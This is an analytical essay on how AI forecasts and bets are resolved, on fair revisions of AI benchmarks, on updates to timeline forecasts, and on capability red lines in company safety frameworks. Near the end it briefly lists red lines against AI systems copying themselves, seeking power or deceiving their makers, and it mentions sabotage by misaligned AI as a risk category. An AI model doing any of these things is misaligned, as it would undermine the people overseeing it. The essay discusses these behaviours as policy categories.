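The judges in the bet between Marcus and Brundage have wide discretion, which they will need to interpret phrases such as "Oscar-caliber". A panel like this can refuse to let someone win on a technicality. But nobody can be sure how it will rule, so a bettor has to predict the judges' decision as well as how the technology will progress.

Naming one judge makes rulings more consistent, but the wording of the question still matters. Ren and Khoja name Litt as the judge of two questions about mathematics. The first repeats the terms of his bet with Besiroglu, and Ren and Khoja gave AI an 85% chance of meeting them by the end of 2029. The second requires AI to outperform most professional mathematicians in every area of mathematics by the end of 2028, and they gave that a 40% chance. Litt has since conceded his bet, but he finds AI excellent in only a small part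 of mathematics. The second question resolves "no" if AI fails in even one niche area.

Judging a milestone by a published number removes most of this discretion. *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from 商傳媒, describes a contract on the prediction market Kalshi about which company will have the best AI model for coding. The winner will be the company with the top coding score on the website LiveBench at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026. Later corrections to the scores will not count.

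In August Anthropic led OpenAI by 85.99 to 83.94. With a gap that small, the winner could depend on which company releases a model a few days before the deadline. The contract covers only nine named companies. If any other company comes top, all nine bets pay nothing, so a trader could be right that Anthropic's model is better than OpenAI's and still lose. A panel of eight experts gave an unlisted company a 9.5% chance of coming top. One unlisted company, Abacus.AI, already held fifth place with a modified version of another company's model.

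In an earlier contract on the prediction market Polymarket, traders bet on which company would have the top AI model at the end of January 2025. The contract relied on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, and alphabetical order would break a tie (Mousterou, 2025). The tie-break rule leaves no room for argument, but it would settle a tie without showing which model was better.

People can also tamper with the source that decides a result. *When prediction markets fail*, a newsletter from the investor a16z crypto, describes a market on the control of territory in Ukraine that depended on one online map. Someone allegedly edited the map to change the result. A company that wanted its model to win could tune it to the questions on a benchmark. LiveBench rewrites its questions from time to time so that models can't rely on memorized answers.

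When traders on Polymarket dispute a result, the holders of a digital token called UMA vote on it. In the best-known dispute, traders had bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit, and then disagreed about whether his outfit was one. According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, $242 million changed hands in this market. The first ruling was "yes", but after nine days and several disputes it became "no". A bet on whether AI has reached "human-level intelligence" could be even harder to settle.

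A vote can also give the decision to people with money at stake. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports a *Wall Street Journal* finding that some of the token holders who ruled on disputes had also bet on the same markets. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) put the total trading volume of disputed Polymarket events at about $972 million, and tested whether language models with web access could decide such disputes as well as the token holders do. If AI models settled questions about AI, however, some would be ruling on their own developers' products.

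### One olympiad, several answers

Even when everyone agrees on the facts, a small difference in wording can change the result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores public predictions, counts the forecast of an olympiad gold medal by 2025 as correct. Google DeepMind's system had scored 35 out of 42 points, which met the threshold for gold. A strict reader could object that no AI won a medal, since only school students can compete for one.

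Cotra asked whether AI would solve the hardest problem in the 2026 contest. The gold-standard results of 2025 would not have counted, because they did not include a solution to that year's hardest problem. In July 2026 AI earned full marks, which required solving every problem, so no one had to judge whether the milestone had been reached.

Other conditions would also have changed which 2025 results counted. OpenAI also reported 35 points that year, but former medalists marked its model's proofs, whereas the olympiad's own graders marked DeepMind's. Only DeepMind's result would have met a requirement for official grading. Neither result would have met a requirement for computer-checkable proofs or for open weights (a model anyone can download and run), because both systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language and neither company had released its model for download.

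Official grading guards against generous marking, open weights let outsiders repeat the test, and a computer-checkable proof hardly needs a human grader. But someone who wanted to know only whether AI could do olympiad mathematics could have got the wrong answer from a question that included all three conditions.

### "Beaten in spirit"

A forecast's wording can conflict with what the forecaster meant. Cotra gave AI about a 20% chance of writing a publishable mathematics paper "from scratch". She counted this prediction as "beaten in spirit", despite the objection that AI could not explain its results well enough to write such a paper, because she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics.

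She knows best what she meant, but she was judging her own forecast seven months later, when she already knew the outcome. People in that position tend to misremember what they expected. Counting the paper as a success worsens her score on this forecast, raising her squared error from 0.04 to 0.64, but it supports her broader conclusion that AI was progressing faster than she had predicted. She published the original wording, the objection and her reasons together, so readers can reject her verdict and score the forecast themselves. In a footnote to Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), she adds that AI agents still write so poorly that they might not meet the literal wording even by the end of the year.

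Two of her other verdicts depended on whether AI must have done a task or only be able to do it. She suspected that the visual novels sold as AI-made had needed more human help than her prediction allowed, but she still called that task probably done because she thought an AI with good software around it could do it. She thought AI might be able to organize the children's party if somebody put enough effort into the setup, but she had seen no example and called the result unclear. Marcus and Brundage avoided this problem by agreeing beforehand that a task would count if AI could feasibly do it.

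### Writing better criteria

Forecasters who care about two outcomes should forecast each one separately. Cotra could have given one probability for a publishable result and another for a publishable paper. The first outcome would probably have happened by August and the second would still have been open, so nobody would have needed to decide which she had meant. A forecaster could do the same with a benchmark score and the practical ability it is supposed to measure.

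It also helps to write down the purpose of a question and to state whether the purpose or the literal wording takes precedence if they conflict. Kurzweil and Kapor wrote down a purpose, but Kapor described a different one in his own argument. They would have found the difference sooner if they had worked through some awkward cases in 2002, such as a machine that is obviously cleverer than the judges. Ren and Khoja worked through such cases for hallucinations. If a model cites a widely trusted article that later proves false, they won't count it as a hallucination. They also won't object if experts can still provoke false statements with specially designed inputs, as long as most ordinary users can't.

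A question that relies on a published source should have a fixed time for checking the source, a rule about later corrections and a substitute in case the source disappears. Forecasters had no such substitute when OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework. If the question lists possible winners, it also needs an "other" option that traders can buy, which would have solved the problem with the Kalshi contract.

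Judges should have no money on the result, and the bettors should choose them before anyone knows who would benefit from a strict or lenient reading of the terms. The bettors should also agree on the number of attempts. Alexander and Vitor agreed to allow the image model ten attempts at each picture, so one lucky success was enough. Kurzweil and Kapor left open whether a single successful trial would count as success.

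Some cases will remain unclear however carefully people write the rules. A forecaster can then publish the score under both interpretations, since a single "yes" or "no" would hide how much the score depends on the interpretation. Bettors have to pay somebody, so they need a default outcome for unclear cases. In the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor, Kapor wins unless a computer passes the Turing test by the end of 2029.

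## When is it fair to change the test after a machine has passed it?

Clear criteria can settle whether a machine has passed a test, but not whether passing shows what people expected it to show. A critic may accept that a computer won at chess and still deny, perhaps correctly, that it was thinking.

In *Machines Who Think*, a history of AI first published in 1979, Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve simple problems, a chorus of critics replied "that's not thinking". That same year, in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted the computer scientist Larry Tesler as saying "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler later said that Hofstadter had misquoted him, and that his words had been "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet."

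The two versions are different complaints. Software that reads printed text or plans a route lost the label "AI" as it became ordinary, which does little harm. Tesler was talking about people who want intelligence to belong only to humans. Their definition excludes any machine, whatever it does, so no test result could count against their view.

There is some experimental evidence that people shift in this way. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin reported in 2023 that people who had read about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human than people who hadn't. But the readers were not necessarily being unfair, because someone who learns that a machine can calculate has a reason to think calculating is not what makes us special.

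### Hofstadter and chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter predicted that no chess-only program would ever be able to beat everyone. A program might one day do so, but it would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as a person, and it might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match. Hofstadter told the *New York Times*, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but thought a machine could play chess without deep thinking, as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3.5 to 2.5. It could examine about 200 million positions a second and could only play chess.

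Hofstadter sounds like one of McCorduck's critics only when he is quoted out of context. In his 1979 book he had predicted that a champion chess program would also be able to hold a conversation, and Deep Blue could not. He had been wrong about the connection between chess and the rest of the mind, and he could say so without redefining intelligence. The same book lists abilities essential to intelligence, such as responding flexibly to situations and making sense of ambiguous messages, and Deep Blue had none of them.

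By Bayes' theorem, how strongly a pass counts as evidence depends on how easily a machine could pass without the quality being tested. Suppose an observer gives a 10% chance that the next champion program will be generally intelligent. If an intelligent program would win the title 90% of the time and a narrow one 1% of the time, a win should raise the observer's confidence to 91%. If a narrow program would win half the time, a win should raise it only to 17%. Deep Blue's win showed that narrow programs had a much better chance than Hofstadter had assumed.

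A critic who looks at how a machine works, or at what else it can do, can fairly conclude that it passed the test by taking a shortcut. But the argument is easy to abuse, because almost any method looks mechanical once people know how it works. If the machine did take a shortcut, it should fail at something else that a thinker could manage, and the critic should be able to say what.

### Revisions that predict something

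The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos drew a similar distinction in 1970. When an observation contradicts a theory, scientists usually keep the theory and add an assumption that explains the contradiction. Lakatos called such a change progressive if it also makes new predictions and some of them turn out to be true, and degenerating if it only protects the theory.

The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice proposed an unseen planet to reconcile an odd orbit with Newton's law of gravity. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, he worked out where another planet would have to be, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that place. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by another planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found. Both proposals were fair, even though the second was wrong, because they told astronomers where to look. If Le Verrier had added that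 Vulcan was too faint to see, he would only have been protecting Newton's law.

The view that chess does not need general intelligence also implied that a machine might master other board games and still be unable to do much else, which is what happened when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016. Other people responded to Deep Blue by setting a new test, which a machine later passed. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, "maybe even longer". It took nineteen years. Hut's forecast was badly wrong, but he had said which game and roughly how long, so nobody could accuse him of moving the goalposts.

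Lakatos thought people could stick with a theory after it starts to degenerate, since theories sometimes recover, as long as they did not "deny its poor public record".

From these cases it is possible to derive three conditions for a fair change of test:

- The critic admits that the machine met the old criterion. Otherwise the critic's own error disappears from the record, and so does the evidence about how well the critic judges such things.
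- The reason for the change would apply whichever side it helped. If brute-force search disqualifies a win at chess, it should also disqualify an impressive failure, such as a program that loses only because its computer is slow.
- The critic fixes a new criterion before the next result is known. This is Lakatos's demand for new predictions, with a date on it.

A revision can meet all of these conditions and still be mistaken, as Hut's was, because they test only whether other people can hold the critic to it.

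### ARC-AGI and its successors

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, designed a benchmark with the chess problem in mind. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that programmers can bring a system to almost any level of skill at one task by giving it enough data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. His benchmark, now called ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles with colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

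Language models did very badly on the ARC-AGI puzzles for years. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the benchmark's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The prize for solving the puzzles required a score of 85%, but a winning entry also had to run on limited computing. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, called the result a breakthrough but wrote that he did not think o3 was AGI. It still failed some very easy puzzles, and he expected it to score below 30% on the next version of the benchmark.

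When that version came out in March 2025, the leading models scored in the low single digits, although at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. In revising the test, Chollet had therefore made a prediction that could have failed, and it held. He also had an earlier reason for replacing the first version. About two weeks before the o3 result, the prize organizers reported that the entries to a 2020 contest could together have solved 49% of the hidden puzzles. Those entries were mostly simple search programs, so too many of the puzzles must have been solvable by brute force. This objection also counted against every earlier score.

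The second version lasted less than a year, compared with five years for the first. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85% on it in February 2026. By then the organizers had already previewed a third version, made up of small video games whose rules and goals the player has to discover.

Replacing a benchmark each time a machine passes it looks rather like putting Tesler's remark into practice. Chollet's answer is a stopping rule. He wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when it is no longer possible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. He at least named a condition for stopping, but he set no deadline. Failed attempts to create such a task can never show that the condition has been met, since a single new one would show that it has not. The rule would be easier to apply if it gave designers a limit, such as a year and a thousand candidate tasks, and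 treated AGI as having arrived if they failed within it.

### The dispute over general intelligence

Some people think the stopping point has already passed. In a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, the philosophers and cognitive and computer scientists Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards, including Turing's. They objected that critics demand perfection or skill at everything, which can't be conditions of general intelligence because no human meets them.

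Their argument makes strong use of the requirement that a reason apply to both sides. That requirement also counts against some objections that seem more serious, such as the one critics often make that a language model does not keep what it learns from one conversation to the next. Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new events after brain surgery in 1953, but his doctors did not conclude that he had lost his intelligence.

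Critics can reply that they care about what a system can do, and that Molaison could not have held most jobs. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, had already set out such a standard. It measures whether a system matches a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, each worth a tenth of the score. GPT-5 scored 57% overall and zero for storing long-term memories. Anyone who used that standard in 2026 to deny that GPT-5 was AGI was not changing the test.

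The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the same point about jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a discussion from November, he rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He says he has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they learn poorly.

Both sides in this dispute can cite a definition that somebody published before the event. In 2018, for example, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is more demanding than holding an intelligent conversation. Written definitions can show whether one person has changed position, but not which of several old definitions was the right one. It would help if people said "matches an adult in nine of ten areas" or "can replace an office worker" instead of "AGI". The AI Futures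 Project, a forecasting group, largely does this. One of its milestones is an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, days after OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, declared that AI companies were damaging the subject by using famous problems as a benchmark. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week. Tao published the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). In it, the medalists first accept that language models can solve major outstanding problems in many fields. They then describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and insight, in a passage quoted in *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*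 (Cornelißen, 2026).

The argument has the same form as Hofstadter's. According to Cornelißen, famous problems served as landmarks because whoever solved one had usually found a new method. If AI can solve them without producing ideas that people can use, a solution is weaker evidence of progress than it used to be.

The standard is not new. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) traces it to William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982 and thought mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding, not how they prove theorems. Thurston applied this standard to the 1976 proof by Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, who used a huge computer calculation to show that four colors are enough for any map. He thought people were unhappy with the proof because it did not help them understand the result, not because they doubted it.

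Two more recent statements also predate the Navier–Stokes result. In June 2026 the Columbia mathematician Michael Harris described expanding human understanding as the primary goal of mathematics (Harris, 2026, *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*). In July Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians that the field needed to start asking about its goals and values (Simons Foundation, 2026, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*).

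It is less clear whether mathematicians have held themselves to the same standard. They have given prizes and jobs to people who solved famous problems, and the Millennium Prizes reward solutions, not explanations. Collas concedes part of this, claiming that the field's economics were based on mistaking a by-product of mathematical work for its real product long before language models existed.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, raises a different objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has kept changing. Mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, although its human-written proof runs to thousands of pages and no individual can fully absorb it. Nguyen expects them to learn to interpret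 AI's proofs together as well. His example also supports the other side a little, since specialists have spent decades writing a shorter and clearer version of that proof.

The declaration is mostly about what mathematics is for, and someone could agree with all of it and still think that AI is extremely intelligent. It becomes an instance of the AI effect only if people use it to argue that the machines did nothing difficult. That argument would need a pass mark, and "conceptual understanding and insight" does not provide one. Mathematicians could set one by predicting whether anyone will use an idea from a particular AI proof to settle another open question within five years.

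The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested something closer to a criterion. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, quotes him as finding very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields. Patel replies that AI has therefore solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. Ord is probably right that these abilities are still missing, and Patel is probably right that much turned out to be possible without them.

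Whatever the signatories' motives, their declaration was on record ten weeks before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. A signatory who then found the proof unilluminating was applying a standard from September. De Toffoli and Duede proposed their definition of proof only after the announcement, so it is easier to suspect that the result prompted it.

### How experts defend failed forecasts

Many people, not only critics of AI, want to explain away a surprise. Over about two decades from the mid-1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some 82,000 probability estimates from 284 people whose job was to comment or advise on politics and economics, and he reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

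For some of the forecasts, Tetlock asked the experts beforehand how likely an outcome was if their own view of the situation was correct, and how likely it was if the main rival view was. These answers determine how much each expert should adjust their confidence in their view once the outcome is known, by the same rule used to compare a sceptical and a bullish view of AI. Experts whose forecasts came true adjusted by roughly the right amount, but those whose forecasts failed adjusted much less than their own figures required. Tetlock called experts who explained most things by one big idea hedgehogs, and those who drew on many smaller ideas foxes. The hedgehogs were worse at adjusting their confidence correctly.

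The experts had seven main defences, all of which are available to people who forecast AI:

| Defence | What someone with a failed AI forecast might say |
|---|---|
| The conditions for the forecast never held | "I assumed that nobody would spend that much on computing" |
| Something outside the theory intervened | "The chip shortage delayed everything" |
| It almost happened | "The system missed the gold medal by one point" |
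| Only the timing was off | "It's coming, just a few years later" |
| Nobody can predict such things | "AI is too chaotic to forecast" |
| It was the right mistake to make | "Better to worry too early than too late" |
| An unlikely thing happened | "I said 5%, not zero" |

Any of these may be true. Google DeepMind did miss gold by one point in 2024, and events with a 5% chance do happen. Tetlock's evidence against the experts is that they used the defences selectively. In a 1998 paper on "close-call" arguments, he found that experts readily accepted that history had nearly gone another way when this would rescue a failed forecast, but rejected the same sort of argument when it threatened their explanation of the past. Both tendencies were stronger in experts who scored high on a measure of the need for closure and simplicity.

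If a reason for changing the test must apply to both sides, someone who says "almost" after a miss should also be willing to say "only just" after a success. Yudkowsky won his olympiad bet with Christiano at the last contest that counted, and an even-handed observer would give that as much weight as the one-point miss the year before.

The defense that "only the timing was off" needs particular care in AI, because most serious forecasters agree that machines will eventually do a great deal and usually disagree mainly about when. Someone who predicted AGI for 2025 and now says 2030 may still be right about the technology, but they got the date wrong, and the date was most of what made the prediction worth recording.

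### The AI Futures Project's changes of mind

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman.

| When | What the group said | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the year the scenario depicts | Trends, wargames and expert advice |
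| January 2026 | Expected dates are a bit later than at publication | Progress somewhat slower than the scenario |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 | Faster progress by coding agents |
| August 2026 | Dates slightly earlier | New ways of measuring progress |
| November 2026 | AI better than the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 | An estimate that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research |

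In November 2025 the group added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 had been its most likely single year and that its median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median often differ, though the explanation could sound like an excuse. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and each of the next few years 12%, 2027 is the most likely year, but the total doesn't pass 50% until 2030. When Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's founder, wrote that its dates were now "a bit longer still", newspapers treated it as a retreat, as in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

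The change in April deserves more suspicion. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) give several reasons based on measurements, including METR's new results on the length of software task that AI can complete. But Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for automated coding. He had thought it would take an AI that could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person three years. He cut this to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. He made the test easier, which is the opposite of the AI effect, but "impressiveness" is about as hard to check as "real understanding". In the change's favor, he announced it, gave both numbers, and made it before any AI had met either.

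In August the group stopped relying on that measure alone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knew what length of task corresponded to full automation, or whether any finite length did. They added two measures, revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. These additions hardly changed the forecasts, so the group probably didn't choose them to reach a date it wanted.

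Less than three months after those forecasts, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. They say their model was wrong and list possible explanations, but could not reach strong conclusions about which is correct. METR's range ran from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so the result would be less surprising if the true figure were near the bottom.

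The new forecast is fairly specific. All the authors expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The first milestone will be hard to judge because it depends on a choice that companies may never have to make. The forecast is also conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown. That condition is reasonable, but the authors are calling for such a slowdown, and nobody will be able to score the forecast if it happens.

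The error was also easy to admit. The update's title says that the intelligence explosion looks likely in 2027 "after all", so admitting the mistake returns the authors to the date that made them famous. It was probably harder for them to say in January that progress was slower than in the scenario.

### Other people who said they had been wrong

Patel started from a longer timeline, writing in November that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason he gives is the speed of AI's progress in mathematics. He recalls that many people had doubts at each step. One doubt was that AI's solutions to open Erdős problems might count for little because no human had tried those problems, but AI then solved a Millennium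 Prize problem in 88 hours.

His change passes most of the tests. He openly says what he used to believe, and he gives a date, 2030, that can be checked. He still argues that models learn poorly on the job, but he explains why this no longer reassures him. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI already does very well, because people can check the results and there are many ideas to combine and try. This leads to a new prediction, that AI research will speed up even while models still struggle in ordinary offices. That prediction would be wrong if AI kept proving theorems but AI research did not speed up.

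Patel's earlier forecasts show how large the change is. The show notes of the Limitless Podcast record his estimate of a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. In a June 2025 essay, he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. The new date is only about two years earlier than 2032, but it is for something much more powerful.

Patel and the AI Futures Project revised most of their forecasts before any event had refuted them, with the exception of the 4% forecast for November. They changed their minds about the future because of what had happened since making the forecasts, which people can do without having failed a test.

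In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, published figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if trends continued. He checked them as that deadline approached and concluded, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), that progress had been faster than they implied. This error was also easy to admit, because critics had accused the original article of believing the hype, and the error supports the article's main argument.

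Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, revised his forecast in the other direction. He had seen good arguments that progress in 2025 might be very fast, perhaps fast enough for AI to succeed at eight-hour software tasks half the time by August. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) concludes that this had not happened. The length of tasks AI could handle was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 days historically, so progress was faster than before but not by nearly as much as the arguments had suggested.

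In August 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models were still no match for top human forecasters on political or social questions. He quotes this a year later in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), where he thinks that it was probably true at the time and that the models are now close. He had doubted them because they did not seem able to produce insights near the frontier of knowledge, but he withdraws that reason because they have since solved important open problems in mathematics. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has more to gain from the new opinion than from the old one. But he also cites results that others can check, such as AI systems holding five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament.

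### Did the records help?

Most of these people could say exactly how wrong they had been because they had written down a number, a date or a flat statement. Without its August model, the AI Futures Project could have said, truthfully, that it had always expected AI to speed up research, and that would have hidden the error. De Neufville could likewise withdraw his sentence without arguing over what he had meant, because it referred to the models of 2025.

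It is much less clear that the records made them willing to admit it. People who publish forecasts, like people who bet, may be readier to admit mistakes anyway, and this list omits anyone who quietly dropped a forecast. Hofstadter conceded to a newspaper after a single game, even though he had given no probability.

Tetlock's experts are the best evidence that recording forecasts is not enough. He recorded their forecasts and how much they said a failure should count against them, but many still defended themselves when they were wrong. He had promised them anonymity, so readers could not compare their excuses with their forecasts. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, publishes under its members' names and aims to revise its dates every quarter. It subtitled the April update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" A group that has said in advance that it will revise its forecasts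 loses less face when it does, and would look odd if it never did.

Forecasts for the next test are already on record. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and the researcher Ege Erdil gave about 20% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). The result will favor Kokotajlo's view by a factor of at least 2.5 if this happens, or Erdil's by at least 1.6 if it doesn't. Erdil also listed what he expects by the end of 2027 without such an explosion, including AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

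## What must a capability red line specify?

A capability red line is meant to oblige an AI company to act if AI crosses it. Kokotajlo and Erdil have recorded what they expect AI to do before 2029, but neither forecast creates such an obligation, even if it comes true.

The evaluation group METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy of this kind that September. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic defined capability levels and the precautions each would need, and promised to pause development if it could not put those precautions in place before reaching the next level. A month later, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended much the same to the whole industry. OpenAI published a framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

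At a summit in Seoul, also in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. They promised to name the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published policies by December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development.

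*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper by Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, gives one example of such a commitment. If a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that ordinary users can't easily get that help from it. Karnofsky thought companies could make promises like this without slowing down AI that wasn't dangerous, and that people who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive could still agree on what to do about it. Even a skeptic should find the promise cheap, because a company that expects a pause to cost $1 billion and sees a 5% chance of having to pause faces an expected cost of only $50 million.

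Scientists have also proposed red lines for governments. In March 2024 Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, issued a statement in Beijing through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Its five red lines would prohibit AI systems from copying or improving themselves without human approval, seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceiving their makers about any of these. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 but left them to choose the lines.

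### Abilities, uses and computing power

The examples offered with the Global Call included a use of AI, mass surveillance, and a capability an AI system might have, self-replication. A red line on a capability applies as soon as a model can do something, even if nobody has asked it to, while a ban on a use applies only when somebody tries it. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans certain kinds of social scoring, but a company may still build a model capable of it.

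OpenAI's original framework had a capability threshold for persuasion. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped that threshold because persuasion did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, which is death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. As a result, forecasters could not score the category in 2025, and a model that became far more persuasive would no longer trigger anything under the framework. OpenAI now relies on rules against using its products for political campaigning and on investigations of influence operations.

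Limits on computing power are the easiest to apply, because a developer can estimate the number of arithmetic operations in a training run before starting it. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But a fixed limit becomes a worse guide to ability as algorithms improve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an illustration in which algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, developers could match the abilities of a 10²⁵-operation model two years later with about a ninth as many operations, well below the EU's threshold. OpenAI uses computing thresholds in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, but not in its *Preparedness Framework*.

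### The parts of a red line

A company that sets a capability red line has to describe the capability, choose how to measure it and state how it will respond if a model crosses the line. It also has to settle who decides whether that has happened and how the text can be changed. The table compares the policies of Anthropic (July 2026), OpenAI (April 2025) and Google DeepMind (version 3.0, September 2025). OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise its framework, but it was still rating models "High" or "Critical" in November.

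| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Help with known chemical or biological weapons; help with new ones; potential for sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, machine-learning research, and misalignment |
| Measurement | No tests fixed in advance; the company argues its case in regular risk reports | Automated tests with preset scores, followed by judgment | Early-warning tests with an alert level |
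| Response | The company's own plans, beside stricter recommendations for the whole industry | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Safeguards, with conditions for halting deployment and development |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal group | Internal governance bodies |
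| Changes | The board approves them after consulting an outside trust | The company's leadership approves them; review at least once a year | Periodic review |

The descriptions differ most in what they compare a model with. A model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what they could get from the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with what would be expected in a world without generative AI. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic uses a world with only the best models of 2023. All of these baselines are fixed, which matters when progress comes in small steps. Suppose each new model adds two percentage points to a novice's chance of making a weapon, and the red line is an increase of ten points. The fifth model reaches the line if the company compares it with the tools of 2021, but no model ever reaches it if the company compares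 each one only with its predecessor.

OpenAI first runs automated tests, having set in advance which scores suggest that a model may have crossed a capability threshold. It can follow these with "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behavior. The final decision rests on "holistic judgment", so a score alone cannot settle it. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capability, because users may later find ways to get better results from the same model.

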